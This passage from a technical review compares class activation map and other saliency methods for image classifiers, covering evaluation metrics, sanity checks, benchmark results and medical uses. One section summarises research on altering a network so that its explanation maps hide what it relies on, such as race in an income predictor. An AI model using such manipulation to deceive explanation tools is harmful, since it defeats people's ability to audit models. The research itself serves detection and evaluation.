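| Grad-CAM++ | 12.82% | 97.84% | 43.99% | 75.86% |
| Smooth Grad-CAM++ | 15.21% | 97.47% | 42.25% | 76.19% |
| Score-CAM | 8.61% | 98.12% | 42.05% | 78.14% |

Domeniconi and colleagues found a trivial map that scores high on ADCC too. Their "HalfCAM" is 0.5 everywhere, except for one pixel at 0 and another at 1. Masking an image with it just darkens the image, which a network can usually still recognise. Complexity is 0.5, and coherency is perfect because the map is the same for every image. If Average Drop is 10%, the formula gives an ADCC of 73%, close to Grad-CAM's score in the table. A darker map, with 0.3 in place of 0.5, would score higher than Score-CAM as long as Average Drop stayed below 29%.

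In tests on 1,000 ImageNet images with ResNet-18, VGG-11, ConvNeXt-Tiny and Swin-Tiny, HalfCAM's Average Drop and ADCC were comparable with those of real methods. A difference of two or three points in ADCC, like the one between Grad-CAM and Score-CAM, is therefore weak evidence that one map explains the network better.

Both scores remain in use. Cai's *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* repeats the warning about Fake-CAM and asks for better metrics, but still relies mainly on ADCC, Increase in Confidence and Average Drop in Deletion. Average Drop in Deletion measures how far the probability falls when the highlighted region is hidden. It has the same weakness as Average Drop, because a map of all ones hides the entire image and causes a large fall. *JAFAR* (2025), which presents a method for enlarging feature maps, uses Average Drop and ADCC to score Grad-CAM maps.

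### When the mask reveals the class

Masked images also differ from the training data, so a fall in probability may only be the network's response to an unusual image. An older test, ROAR (Remove and Retrain), deals with this by training a new classifier on the altered images. If the map highlights the important pixels, the new classifier should do badly without them.

However, the retrained classifier can use the location of the removed pixels as a clue. Suppose the task is to tell whether an object is on the left or the right. A good map marks the object, and the test replaces it with a grey patch. The retrained classifier can use the patch's position to give the right answer, so its accuracy stays high, which wrongly makes the map look bad.

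Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, measured how much information about an image's class the masks contain. They trained a ResNet-18 only on black and white masks from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. With masks from one explanation method, it recognised the class almost 80% of the time, compared with 85% for a classifier that saw the full images.

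They describe the leak with mutual information, written $I(A;B)$, which measures how much knowing $A$ reduces uncertainty about $B$. If $C$ is the class, $M$ the mask and $x'$ the altered image, then

$$I(x';C) = I(C;x'\mid M) + I(C;M) - I(C;M\mid x').$$

The left side determines how accurate the retrained classifier can be. The first term on the right is the information in the remaining pixels, which is what the test should measure. The second is the information in the mask's shape. The third cancels the second if the mask is hard to detect in the altered image. With a plain grey patch, the mask is obvious, so the third term is zero and all the information leaked by the mask's shape remains.

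Their remedy is to make the removed area hard to see. They replace each missing pixel with a weighted average of its eight neighbours, plus a little noise. Each direct neighbour has a weight of 1/6 and each diagonal one 1/12, so if the direct neighbours are 0.6 and the diagonal ones 0.3, the pixel gets 0.5 before noise. Where neighbours are missing too, the method solves the equations for all the missing pixels together.

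This made the test much more consistent. A good map should do well whether the test removes the most important or the least important pixels first. The correlation between the two orders' rankings of eight explanation methods was −0.01 with a fixed fill colour and 0.61 with the new filling. Retraining also became unnecessary, because rankings with and without it had correlations of 0.84 and 0.94 for the two orders. The version without retraining is called ROAD (Remove and Debias) and takes less than 1% of the computing time of the version with it.

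Domeniconi and colleagues turn it into a single score:

$$\text{ROAD} = \frac{1}{|K|}\sum_{k\in K}\Big(P_c(I_k^{\text{least}})-P_c(I_k^{\text{most}})\Big), \qquad K=\{0.2,\,0.4,\,0.6,\,0.8\}.$$

$I_k^{\text{least}}$ is the image with the least important fraction $k$ of its pixels removed, and $I_k^{\text{most}}$ is the image with the most important fraction $k$ removed. If the probability is 0.9 for the first image and 0.3 for the second, the difference is 0.6. A map that ranks pixels at random should score about zero.

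All eight methods in the study by Rong and colleagues were variants of two techniques that produce fine pixel-level maps. An enlarged 7×7 map has far fewer possible shapes, so its shape may leak less information, but Rong and colleagues did not test this. ROAD is also sensitive to a map's shape. In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023), blurring the maps lowered the classifier's accuracy under ROAD in most comparisons. Lower accuracy counts as a better score when the most important pixels are removed first, yet blurring a finished map cannot add information about the network. Maps built from intermediate feature maps are already smooth, so ROAD may favor them over pixel-level methods.

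### ARCC and images with a known answer

ARCC, the score used earlier to evaluate RefineCAM, is ADCC with ROAD in place of Average Drop:

$$\text{ARCC} = \frac{3}{\dfrac{1}{\text{Coh}}+\dfrac{1}{1-\text{Com}}+\dfrac{1}{\text{ROAD}}}.$$

If HalfCAM has a ROAD score of 0.05, its ARCC is only 0.13. In the ImageNet test, HalfCAM scored low on both ROAD and ARCC, as did a near copy of Fake-CAM and a map of random values.

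Domeniconi and colleagues kept complexity and coherency in ARCC because ROAD depends only on how the pixels rank by saliency. They raised every value of a Grad-CAM++ map to the power of 1/8, which turns 0.1 into 0.75 and makes most of the map bright. ROAD stayed at 0.71, while ARCC fell from 0.83 to 0.63. The brightened map is harder to read, but complexity rewards small highlights whether or not the network used a small region, and coherency rewards stability, so only one of ARCC's three parts tests faithfulness directly.

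To find out which metric can be trusted, they needed images for which the right map is known. They pasted circles, squares and triangles, either filled or empty, onto crowded scenes from the *Where's Waldo?* picture books, which gave six classes. The shapes varied randomly in colour, size, rotation and position. All classes had the same range of backgrounds, so the background carried no information about the class. The networks classified about 99% of the test images correctly, even though these had new backgrounds. They took the pixels of the shape as the true map.

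They computed maps with ten methods on the same four networks. Five were CAM methods, applied to the shallowest stage: Grad-CAM++, LayerCAM, Score-CAM, ShapleyCAM and Guided Grad-CAM. The others, such as LIME and Integrated Gradients, do not depend on a target layer. The similarity between a map $L$ and the true map $T$ was

$$\text{sim}(L,T)=\frac{L\cdot T}{\lVert L\rVert\,\lVert T\rVert}.$$

This is 1 for a perfect map. If the shape covers 1% of the image, a map of all ones gets 0.1.

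The second benchmark was FunnyBirds, a set of artificial birds with removable parts. Its score averages three measures: how well the map captures the parts the network needs, how closely the importance it assigns to each part matches the change in the output when that part is removed, and how well it picks out the right parts when the target class changes.

A good metric should give high scores to maps that do well on these benchmarks. On the shapes, ARCC had the highest correlation with the true quality of the maps. On FunnyBirds, the correlations for ARCC and ROAD were too close to separate. Average Drop had the lowest correlation on both.

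The result for Average Drop agrees with the evidence from the trivial maps, but the formula printed in the paper divides the fall in probability by the masked score instead of the original score. With that formula, a fall from 0.8 to 0.1 counts as 700% instead of 87.5%. This may be a misprint, but if the experiments used the same formula, a few extreme images could have lowered the correlation.

ARCC's lead over ROAD on the shapes is less convincing. The shapes are often small, which favors a metric that gives higher scores to small highlights. The similarity measure also depends on the values in the map, which ROAD does not use. ARCC had no lead on FunnyBirds, where the ground truth comes from removing parts and observing the effect on the network.

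The true maps may include pixels that the networks did not use. An accuracy of 99% shows that the networks used the shapes, but not that they used every pixel of them, since one corner may be enough to recognise a triangle. The benchmark can therefore detect a map that highlights the background, but it may penalise one that correctly highlights only the corner. It also covers only four networks, and Domeniconi and colleagues acknowledge that their images lack the variety of natural scenes. The metrics could rank differently on photographs where the background helps to identify the class.

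### Results reported only in Average Drop

Many comparisons in this field rely on Average Drop. The most doubtful ones use the whole map without reporting how much of the image it leaves visible. In the ResNet-50 results above, Grad-CAM++ has a much lower Average Drop than Grad-CAM, but its maps are also twice as bright, so the lower drop alone does not show that its channel weights are better.

Score-CAM's lead over Smooth Grad-CAM++ is better supported. Both methods' maps have an average brightness of about 42%, yet Average Drop is 8.61% for Score-CAM and 15.21% for Smooth Grad-CAM++. On VGG-16, Score-CAM beats Grad-CAM++ even though its maps are darker. Brightness cannot explain these gaps, but Score-CAM still benefits from choosing its weights by masking similar to the test's.

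Comparisons that keep the same number of pixels for every method are more reliable, since a uniform map then has no advantage. In such comparisons, Ablation-CAM beats Grad-CAM++ on VGG-16 and Relevance-CAM beats Grad-CAM at stage 3 of ResNet-50, both by more than 20 points. The masked images are still unnatural, but this is true for both methods, so gaps this large probably reflect a real difference between the maps. Gaps of one or two points are less reliable. L-CAM, TAME and Opti-CAM optimise the score of the masked image, so even a large lead for them needs support from another kind of test.

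### Randomising the network

Other tests change the network instead of the image. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) observed that some saliency maps look much like the output of an edge detector, which does not depend on the network. They therefore introduced the randomisation test, which replaces the network's weights with random ones, starting at the output. If the map hardly changes, it cannot explain what the network has learned.

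A second test uses a new network, trained on images with shuffled labels until it has memorised more than 95% of those labels. This network has learned no real connection between images and classes, so its maps should differ from those of a network trained on the correct labels.

Grad-CAM passed both tests, but guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies the maps from the other two methods. Grad-CAM's result depends partly on the similarity measure. Under the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares local patterns of brightness, its maps for Inception v3 stayed about as similar to the originals as the maps from the two methods that failed.

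Later work found three problems with the test, the first of which is the choice of task. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, note that an image of a handwritten digit contains only the digit, so even a random network may produce a map that highlights it. They built tasks in which a correct map would highlight only part of the image. In one, each image combined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the first determined the label. The trained network's maps highlighted the espresso, while a random network's maps highlighted both. Guided backpropagation now passed, as did the plain gradient, the only other method they tested.

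The second problem is that noise scores well under SSIM. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, proved that a map of random noise gets close to the best possible result, because two unrelated patterns have almost no similarity. A noisy method therefore looks sensitive to the network even if its map is useless.

They also showed that a faithful map should not change completely when only the top layers are random. If the lower layers do not respond to the surface of a lake, the layers above them cannot either, so the lake should be dark in the map both before and after the top layers are randomised. In ResNets, shortcuts around the random layers preserve even more of the original signal. In tests that covered parts of the image, guided backpropagation did better than several gradient methods that had done better than it in the randomisation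 test.

Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, revised the test in two ways. One version averages the maps for 50 slightly altered copies of the image to reduce the noise. The other randomises the whole network at once and measures how much more disordered the map becomes. If $\xi$ is the entropy of the map's values, $e$ the original map and $\hat{e}$ the map from the random network, the score is

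$$\frac{\xi(\hat{e})-\xi(e)}{\xi(e)}.$$

An increase in entropy from 2.0 to 2.5 gives 0.25. The new score changed the ranking of the methods considerably, and guided backpropagation moved ahead of the plain gradient. In some settings, Grad-CAM ranked below a map of random values by a small margin. No method was best on every combination of network and dataset.

Hedström and colleagues then evaluated the tests by checking whether their results stayed stable under small disturbances and changed under large ones. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the original test and its two revisions scored between 0.52 and 0.74. Every explanation method they examined produced at least somewhat different explanations when the network was randomized. The test can therefore rule out a method that ignores the network, but it is a poor way to choose among methods that depend on it.

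### Highlighting what the network cannot see

Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024), in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, built a network for which part of the correct saliency map is known. They used a version of VGG-16 with 14×14 final feature maps, and permanently set to zero all connections from the lower nine rows of these maps to the first fully connected layer. The upper rows also respond to parts of the image below them, so only the bottom 54 rows of pixels, or 24% of the image, have no effect on the output. After training on ImageNet, the network classified 66.5% of images correctly, compared with 71.5% for the same network with those connections intact.

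They made two sets of 100 test images, each showing two animals of the same class, one above the other. In one set they joined two photographs, and in the other they used an image generator. The lower animal was in or mostly in the blind area. For each saliency map $\Lambda$, they calculated

$$\mu = \frac{\lVert \Lambda_{\text{blind}}\rVert_2}{\lVert \Lambda\rVert_2},$$

which should be zero. A uniform map would score 49.1%, the square root of the blind area's share of the image.

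| Method | Joined photographs | Generated images |
|---|---|---|
| HiResCAM | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Score-CAM | 19.9% | 18.5% |
| Ablation-CAM | 21.0% | 20.8% |
| Grad-CAM | 22.7% | 21.6% |
| Grad-CAM++ | 28.8% | 28.5% |
| Opti-CAM | 32.7% | 32.0% |
| Eigen-CAM | 51.7% | 55.8% |

Every method except HiResCAM highlighted an animal that could not have affected the prediction. Eigen-CAM did no better than a uniform map, as expected for a method that ignores the classifier.

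The cause is the single weight per channel, as in the earlier example of the cat's and the dog's fur. The derivative of the class score is zero in the blocked rows, but Grad-CAM applies the channel's average derivative to both animals. HiResCAM uses each cell's own derivative, so the blocked rows get zero. The experiment did not include LayerCAM, but it should also give zero there because it too uses each cell's own derivative.

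Taimeskhanov and colleagues also proved that Grad-CAM highlights the blind area on average in a simple network with random weights. This is weaker evidence than the experiment with the trained network. With random weights, the sum of the weighted maps is positive about as often as it is negative, and ReLU removes the negative values, so the average has to be positive.

HiResCAM's map was blank over the lower 61% of the image, although the network was unable to use only 24%. The other 37% that the map left blank could influence the prediction through the convolutions. HiResCAM assigned that influence to cells higher up because its guarantee applies to cells of the last layer, not to the pixels behind them.

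Average Drop could not have detected the failure. The network's output is the same whether a map shows or hides the blind area, so highlighting that area does not worsen the map's score. Opti-CAM, which Taimeskhanov and colleagues had tuned for a low Average Drop, highlighted the area more than Grad-CAM did.

The experiment applies to networks like VGG-16, which can treat each position differently. ResNet-50 cannot have a wall of this kind after its last convolutional layer, because global average pooling weights all positions equally. At earlier layers of ResNet-50, the derivatives vary between positions, so the same error is possible.

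### Networks altered to mislead

A developer may also want the map to be wrong. Heo, Joo and Moon (2019), in *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation*, describe one who discovers that an income predictor uses race and, instead of fixing it, alters the network so that the explanation no longer shows this. When they did this on a standard income dataset, the explanation stopped giving high importance to race and sex, while the network's accuracy stayed essentially the same.

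For images, they continued training VGG-19, ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121 with the loss

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{class}}+\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{fool}}.$$

A network can be trained to produce misleading saliency maps by using a loss with two terms. The first term keeps the predictions accurate, and the second changes the maps. For example, the second term can measure the distance between the saliency map and a frame-shaped map, so that the network learns to highlight the borders of every image. Another version swapped the maps for "African elephant" and "fire truck" in pictures that contained both. Top-1 accuracy on ImageNet fell by only about 2%, and the maps were misleading across the validation set, not just on chosen images. Altering a network to fool one explanation method often fooled others as well. Grad-CAM was among the methods fooled, although it had passed the randomisation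 test.

In ResNet-50, this can be true even though the last layer's map is exactly linked to the logit, for two reasons. Each cell of that layer can draw on most of the image, so training can move evidence about an elephant in the middle into cells at the edge. The map then correctly shows how much each cell contributes to the logit, but not where the evidence is in the image. Training can also add the same pattern to the maps of all classes, which does not change the softmax output. Subtracting the raw maps of two classes would remove a shared pattern, but it would not reveal evidence that has moved to other cells.

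## Trade-offs against gradient and perturbation methods

The alternatives to combining feature maps are gradient methods, which differentiate the class score with respect to the pixels, and perturbation methods, which change the image and record the new score. Extra computation improves the results on some networks but hardly at all on others, and some of the reported differences between methods come from the layer at which each one works.

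### Scoring pixels and image regions

The simplest pixel-level method, Input×Gradient, multiplies each pixel value by the derivative of the class score with respect to that pixel. Integrated Gradients, from 2017, averages the derivative along a straight path from a baseline image $x'$ to the real image $x$:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial S_c\big(x'+t(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,dt.$$

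The values of all pixels add up to $S_c(x)-S_c(x')$. Averaging over the path deals with saturation, but the result depends on the baseline. With a black baseline, the first factor is zero for every black pixel, so a black beetle on white paper gets a value of zero even if the network relies on it. DeepLIFT, which LIFT-CAM applies to channels, can also assign values to pixels. It also compares the image with a reference, but needs only one backward pass.

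LIME and KernelSHAP use only the network's inputs and outputs. On images, both usually divide the picture into superpixels, which are patches of similar colour, and hide random selections of them. If $z_i$ is 1 when superpixel $i$ is visible and 0 when it is hidden, they fit a linear model to the recorded scores,

$$f(z)\approx w_0+\sum_i w_i z_i,$$

and use $w_i$ as the importance of the superpixel. LIME gives masked images more weight in the fit the closer they are to the original. KernelSHAP chooses the weights so that the coefficients become Shapley values. With $n$ superpixels, an image that shows $m$ of them gets the weight

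$$\frac{n-1}{\binom{n}{m}\,m\,(n-m)}.$$

This is infinite for the empty and the complete image, so the linear model has to match both exactly.

The earlier example of the dog, whose head or tail alone is enough for a score of 1, shows how much the weighting matters. KernelSHAP gives each part 0.5, and so does LIME if it weights all four combinations equally. But if the image with both parts hidden gets almost no weight, LIME behaves like Ablation-CAM and gives each part almost 0, because hiding a single part never changes the score.

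### Eight methods on the same images

The papers on TAME provide the broadest comparison under one protocol. Ntrougkas and colleagues first compared six methods on 2,000 ImageNet validation images, then added Ablation-CAM, IIA and the ROAD test for T-TAME. In the table, "drop" is Average Drop with the whole map or the top 15% of the pixels. The ROAD column gives a single score in percentage points, calculated with the earlier formula over removals from 10% to 90%. Lower drop and higher ROAD values are better.

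| Method | Passes (VGG-16 / ResNet-50) | VGG-16: drop, 100% | VGG-16: drop, 15% | VGG-16: ROAD | ResNet-50: drop, 100% | ResNet-50: drop, 15% | ResNet-50: ROAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 1 / 1 | 32.1% | 84.2% | 49.8 | 13.6% | 78.6% | 54.4 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 1 / 1 | 30.8% | 82.7% | 49.1 | 13.6% | 79.6% | 52.1 |
| Score-CAM | 512 / 2,048 | 27.8% | 75.7% | 50.9 | 11.0% | 78.7% | 49.8 |
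| Ablation-CAM | 2,048 / 8,192 | 34.9% | 77.0% | 53.0 | 13.6% | 79.6% | 52.0 |
| RISE | 4,000 / 8,000 | 8.7% | 78.7% | 53.3 | 11.1% | 82.1% | 56.8 |
| IIA | 12 / 12 | 25.4% | 87.7% | 32.1 | 21.6% | 87.8% | 41.5 |
| L-CAM-Img | 1 / 1 | 12.2% | 74.2% | 51.4 | 11.1% | 79.4% | 52.1 |
| TAME | 1 / 1 | 9.3% | 73.3% | 55.8 | 7.8% | 78.6% | 49.5 |

The pass counts come from Ntrougkas and colleagues and leave out the backward pass of the gradient-based methods. Their counts for Ablation-CAM are four times the number of channels, although the method needs only one run per channel.

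On VGG-16, the extra computation that Score-CAM and Ablation-CAM use to set channel weights improved results. Both scored at least seven points higher than Grad-CAM when the test kept only 15% of the pixels, and both had better ROAD values. On ResNet-50, their 15% scores were no better than Grad-CAM's and their ROAD values were worse. This fits the structure of the two networks, since ResNet-50's gradients already give the exact effect of its last feature maps on the logit.

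RISE had the best ROAD value on ResNet-50 but the second-worst drop at 15%. On VGG-16, its drop was very low with the whole map but rose to 78.7% at 15%, three points worse than Score-CAM's. Bright maps that leave most of the image visible would produce this pattern.

TAME's low drops are expected because its training loss rewards nearly the same thing. ROAD is a more independent check, and its results depend on the network. TAME was the best of the eight methods on VGG-16 but second to last on ResNet-50, almost five points behind Grad-CAM. Ntrougkas and colleagues attribute the ResNet-50 result to the network's coarse feature maps, which make the explanations overly smooth and the order of the less important pixels noisy. This explanation is hard to accept because Grad-CAM works on a coarser grid (7×7 instead of 28×28) and ordered those pixels better. In the later P-TAME paper, members of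 the same group instead blamed a grid that was too fine.

IIA had the worst ROAD results on both networks, although Barkan and colleagues had reported that it outperformed existing methods. A method's ranking in the paper that introduced it is evidently a weak guide to how it will perform elsewhere.

Pass counts also don't distinguish computation done for each image from computation done in advance. In Sattarzadeh and colleagues' timings on ResNet-50, RISE took more than 1,000 times as long per image as Grad-CAM. TAME is about as fast as Grad-CAM once trained, but its training takes as many forward passes as RISE needs to explain 2,500 images. For a few hundred images, RISE therefore requires less computation than TAME, and Grad-CAM requires less than either for any number of images.

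### Fine maps and noisy maps

The TAME comparison omits SISE and Poly-CAM. In its own tests, SISE scored about five points better than Grad-CAM in Average Drop on ResNet-50, with the top 15% of pixels. Poly-CAM's evaluation is more useful here because Englebert and colleagues also included pixel-gradient methods and occlusion. Occlusion slides a 64×64 patch across the image in steps of eight pixels and records the fall in the class score. SmoothGrad averages the pixel gradient over 50 noisy copies of the image. The sensitivity column gives the largest change in the map over ten slightly altered copies of the image, so lower is better.

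| Method | VGG-16: insertion | VGG-16: deletion | ResNet-50: insertion | ResNet-50: deletion | ResNet-50: sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input×Gradient | 0.37 | 0.12 | 0.47 | 0.18 | 0.72 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.41 | 0.10 | 0.52 | 0.16 | 0.53 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.54 | 0.20 | 0.62 | 0.29 | 7.78 |
| Occlusion | 0.62 | 0.23 | 0.66 | 0.33 | 3.44 |
| RISE | 0.62 | 0.18 | 0.67 | 0.28 | 0.78 |
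| Grad-CAM | 0.58 | 0.18 | 0.65 | 0.31 | 0.02 |
| Poly-CAM | 0.61 | 0.15 | 0.67 | 0.28 | 0.07 |

Integrated Gradients had the best deletion scores on both networks but nearly the worst insertion scores. Englebert and colleagues explain that gradient methods pick out the pixels whose change affects the output most, so removing them almost inevitably lowers the score. The poor insertion scores show that these pixels are not sufficient for the prediction. Someone who looked only at insertion would choose RISE or occlusion instead. Occlusion matched RISE's insertion score on VGG-16 with 441 passes instead of 6,000, but its deletion score was clearly worse.

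The maps built from feature maps were far more stable. On ResNet-50, Grad-CAM's maps changed about 1/25 as much as those from Integrated Gradients. A map that shifts when the image changes invisibly is hard to use, but stability alone proves little, since a map that ignored the image would never change.

The hand-picked examples show what higher resolution can add. On a spotted salamander, every method highlighted the animal, but only Poly-CAM picked out the spots. In a photograph of oranges with a smile drawn on them, Poly-CAM highlighted the fruit and left out the smile, while SmoothGrad seemed to give the smile more importance than the texture of the peel. Integrated Gradients has the finest grid, with one value for every pixel, but its highlights are scattered over many small points, so grid size is a poor guide to how much detail a reader can trust.

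### DeepLIFT against the CAM methods

The 2026 ARCC comparison by Domeniconi and colleagues is the only one here that covers DeepLIFT, LIME and KernelSHAP. The last two rows give the best of five CAM methods on each network, first at a single shallow layer and then with RefineCAM.

| Method | VGG-11 | ResNet-18 | ConvNeXt-Tiny | Swin-Tiny |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.19 | 0.14 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
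| KernelSHAP | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Input×Gradient | 0.33 | 0.23 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.44 | 0.33 | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.54 | 0.37 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| Best CAM method, shallow layer | 0.44 | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.41 |
| Best CAM method with RefineCAM | 0.49 | 0.57 | 0.65 | 0.50 |

DeepLIFT beat every CAM method on VGG-11, even with RefineCAM. On ResNet-18 it only tied with the shallow versions of Grad-CAM++ and Score-CAM, and on the two newer networks, ConvNeXt and Swin, it was among the worst methods. All the pixel-gradient methods did worse on those two networks than on VGG-11, so results from the VGG family may be a poor guide to current networks.

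The choice of layer probably decided the outcome on VGG-11, because DeepLIFT was compared only with CAM methods that started from the shallowest stage, not with ordinary last-layer maps. The low scores of LIME and KernelSHAP may also partly reflect their settings, since both methods depend heavily on the number of samples and the choice of superpixels.

### Comparing methods at the same layer

Grad-CAM normally works on the last convolutional layer and Integrated Gradients on the pixels, so a comparison between them doesn't show whether a difference comes from the attribution rule or the layer. To separate the two, both rules can be applied to the same layer, because any method that assigns importance to pixels can also assign it to the cells of a feature map.

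For ResNet-50's last feature maps, the answer follows from the algebra. As in the comparison of CAM and Grad-CAM, the derivative of the logit with respect to a cell of channel $k$ is always $w_k^c/Z$. Input×Gradient multiplies this by the cell's value. Integrated Gradients averages a constant, so with a baseline of zeros it gives the same product. DeepLIFT also gives this product, because its proportional split is exact for a linear layer. Adding up the channels yields

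$$\frac{1}{Z}\sum_k w_k^c A^k(x,y),$$

which is CAM's map divided by the number of cells, and Grad-CAM's map before ReLU. All the differences between these methods on ResNet-50 therefore come from where they are applied and how their maps are processed afterwards.

Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2022) compared these methods experimentally in *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*. They evaluated all methods at the same layers, arguing that using different layers skews the comparison. One test used grids of photographs from different classes, where a good map for one class stays inside that class's photograph. Much of Grad-CAM's advantage over Integrated Gradients and Input×Gradient disappeared when those methods were also applied at the last convolutional layer. Smoothing the maps afterwards improved some methods considerably.

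Rebuffi and colleagues' pointing-game results agree with this. At the last stage, Grad-CAM and the sum of products (Input×Gradient on feature maps) scored within half a point of each other on both VGG-16 and ResNet-50.

Grad-CAM still has two weaknesses when methods are compared at the same layer, both because it gives each whole channel a single weight. At earlier layers, its maps lose class specificity much faster than maps from methods that weight each position separately. Even at the last layer, it can highlight regions that cannot affect the output, as it did on the altered VGG-16.

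### Searching for a small set of regions

RISE is no longer the strongest perturbation method on the insertion and deletion metrics. The leading methods search for the regions that restore the prediction fastest. A greedy search starts with the whole image hidden, reveals the region that raises the class probability most, and repeats until it has ranked all regions.

A greedy first choice can be poor if two regions are useful only together. Gu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Good Initialization Is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution*, therefore choose a set of regions before the greedy search begins. Their method TRACE divides the image into 64 superpixels and works as follows:

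1. Draw 32 random sets of eight superpixels and measure the class probability with only each set visible.
2. Keep the seven best sets and make their superpixels more likely to appear in the next draw.
3. Repeat this for five rounds and take the best set found.
4. Rank the superpixels in this set, keep the top ones, and let the greedy search rank the rest.

On images that ResNet-101 classified correctly, the insertion score was 0.466 for the plain pixel gradient, 0.622 for RISE, 0.841 for greedy search and 0.848 for greedy search with TRACE. TRACE also reduced the number of forward passes per image from about 4,080 to 3,730. It made the deletion score slightly worse, from 0.130 to 0.142, but both values are far better than RISE's 0.248. TRACE improved the insertion score more on CLIP's larger vision transformer, from 0.843 to 0.868.

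Search does much better than RISE on these tests for roughly the same amount of computation. But it optimises the probability with only the chosen regions visible, which is almost exactly what insertion measures, so its insertion score mainly shows that the optimisation works, as a low Average Drop does for TAME. Gu and colleagues did not include a CAM-type method for ResNet-101, so the result cannot be compared directly with Grad-CAM's. The maps are also fairly coarse, since the 64 superpixels average 784 pixels each, the area of a 28×28 square.

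A more basic difficulty is that an image may contain several sets of regions that each suffice. When Gu and colleagues enlarged the set from four to six superpixels on the vision transformer, on average only 43% of the top four in the larger set were also in the smaller one. Something similar happens on ResNet-50. Byra and Skibbe (2025), in *Generating visual explanations from deep networks using implicit neural representations*, train a small network for each image that turns pixel coordinates into a mask. Starting from different random weights sometimes gave masks that did not overlap at all, though each was a plausible explanation. They then penalized overlap with earlier masks to produce several explanations on purpose. Some covered the object and others covered the surroundings that usually accompany it.

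A search finds one set of evidence that would be enough on its own, and there may be others. A weighted sum of feature maps shows all the evidence at the chosen layer in one picture, but does not show which parts would be enough on their own.

### Access, training and the number of classes

The families differ most in what they require from the user:

| Method | Internal feature maps | Gradients | Training images | Cost of maps for all classes |
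|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAM | Yes | No | No | One forward pass |
| Grad-CAM, LayerCAM | Yes | Yes | No | One backward pass per class |
| Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT | No | Yes | No | One or more backward passes per class |
| Score-CAM, Poly-CAM | Yes | No | No | One set of masked images |
| RISE, LIME, KernelSHAP | No | No | No | One set of masked images |
| Region search | No | No | No | A new search per class |
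| TAME | Yes | In training only | Yes | One forward pass |

The gap in compute narrows when a user wants maps for many classes, as the last column shows. Each masked image gives the network's scores for all classes, so 4,000 passes of RISE on VGG-16 are enough for 1,000 class maps, while Grad-CAM needs 1,000 backward passes. Most users want maps for only two or three classes, though, and for them Grad-CAM still takes far less compute.

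Using the class score does not guarantee a class-specific map. In a photograph with two cats and a cardboard box, all three variants of Poly-CAM separated the tabby from the Persian, but the two that hide regions failed to separate the box, while the one that tests regions on their own succeeded. As in the earlier barn example, tests that hide regions tend to spread the map beyond the object.

### Medical images

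In medicine, users often want to know whether a network found the diseased tissue or something that merely accompanies it. *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui et al., 2022) compared maps from seven saliency methods with radiologists' outlines of ten kinds of findings, and measured how well other radiologists matched the same outlines. Grad-CAM generally located the findings best, but all seven methods did significantly worse than the radiologists. The gap between Grad-CAM and the radiologists was largest for findings that were small or had complex shapes.

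A coarse grid probably explains part of this. In the 2026 tests of SVD-Fusion CAM on brain scans, adding a finer layer helped, but even the best version missed more than half the tumours.

Such benchmarks test the map and the network together, so a mismatch can come from the network rather than the map. Englebert and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 to detect abnormalities in bone X-rays and looked at two images that it had labelled abnormal, only one of which contained a fracture. The class activation maps suggested that the network relied mostly on the plaster cast, a real case of the problem illustrated earlier by the cross on X-rays.

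In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology*, Innani, You and colleagues (2026) ask separately whether changing the highlighted region changes the prediction and whether the explanation makes sense to a pathologist. A map can meet either criterion without meeting the other.

Their review covers more than 100 studies of digitised tissue slides, where the trade-offs between the families become extreme. Perturbation methods work even on a vendor's closed product. But a slide with one billion pixels contains about 20,000 tiles of 224×224 pixels, so explaining every tile with 4,000 masks would take 80 million passes. Black or single-coloured patches also don't look like real tissue, and the network's reaction to them distorts the map. Gradient-based maps need much less computation but vary with the scanner, the stain and the hospital.

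Experts disagree about how much explainability matters for approval. A panel of 37 experts convened by the European Society for Medical Oncology rated performance and generalisability as essential for AI-based biomarkers, but explainability only as recommended. Innani and colleagues consider explanations a strong contributor to trust, especially in early adoption and high-stakes decisions, but not always a strict requirement.

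### Choosing a method

Eshghi and colleagues conclude that these methods cannot be ranked along one dimension, since the fast ones are coarse, the gradient-free ones are often costly or sensitive to the design of the mask, and the high-resolution ones can amplify noise. The choice is easier for a specific task:

| Need | Suitable method | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| A quick check of a ResNet-type CNN | Grad-CAM at the last layer | About 49 cells for the whole image |
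| An exact division of the logit among cells | CAM, or HiResCAM if the network has no pooling | Requires a single linear layer at the end |
| A network with several fully connected layers | LIFT-CAM, or Ablation-CAM without gradients | Approximate, or hundreds of passes |
| Small objects or fine structures | LayerCAM, or Poly-CAM without gradients | Noise, or thousands of passes |
| The difference between two similar classes | Finer-CAM | Depends on the reference class |
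| Access to inputs and outputs only | RISE | Thousands of passes |
| A small region that suffices for the prediction | Region search | Other regions may suffice too |
| Maps for many images from one fixed network | TAME | Needs training images and an independent test |

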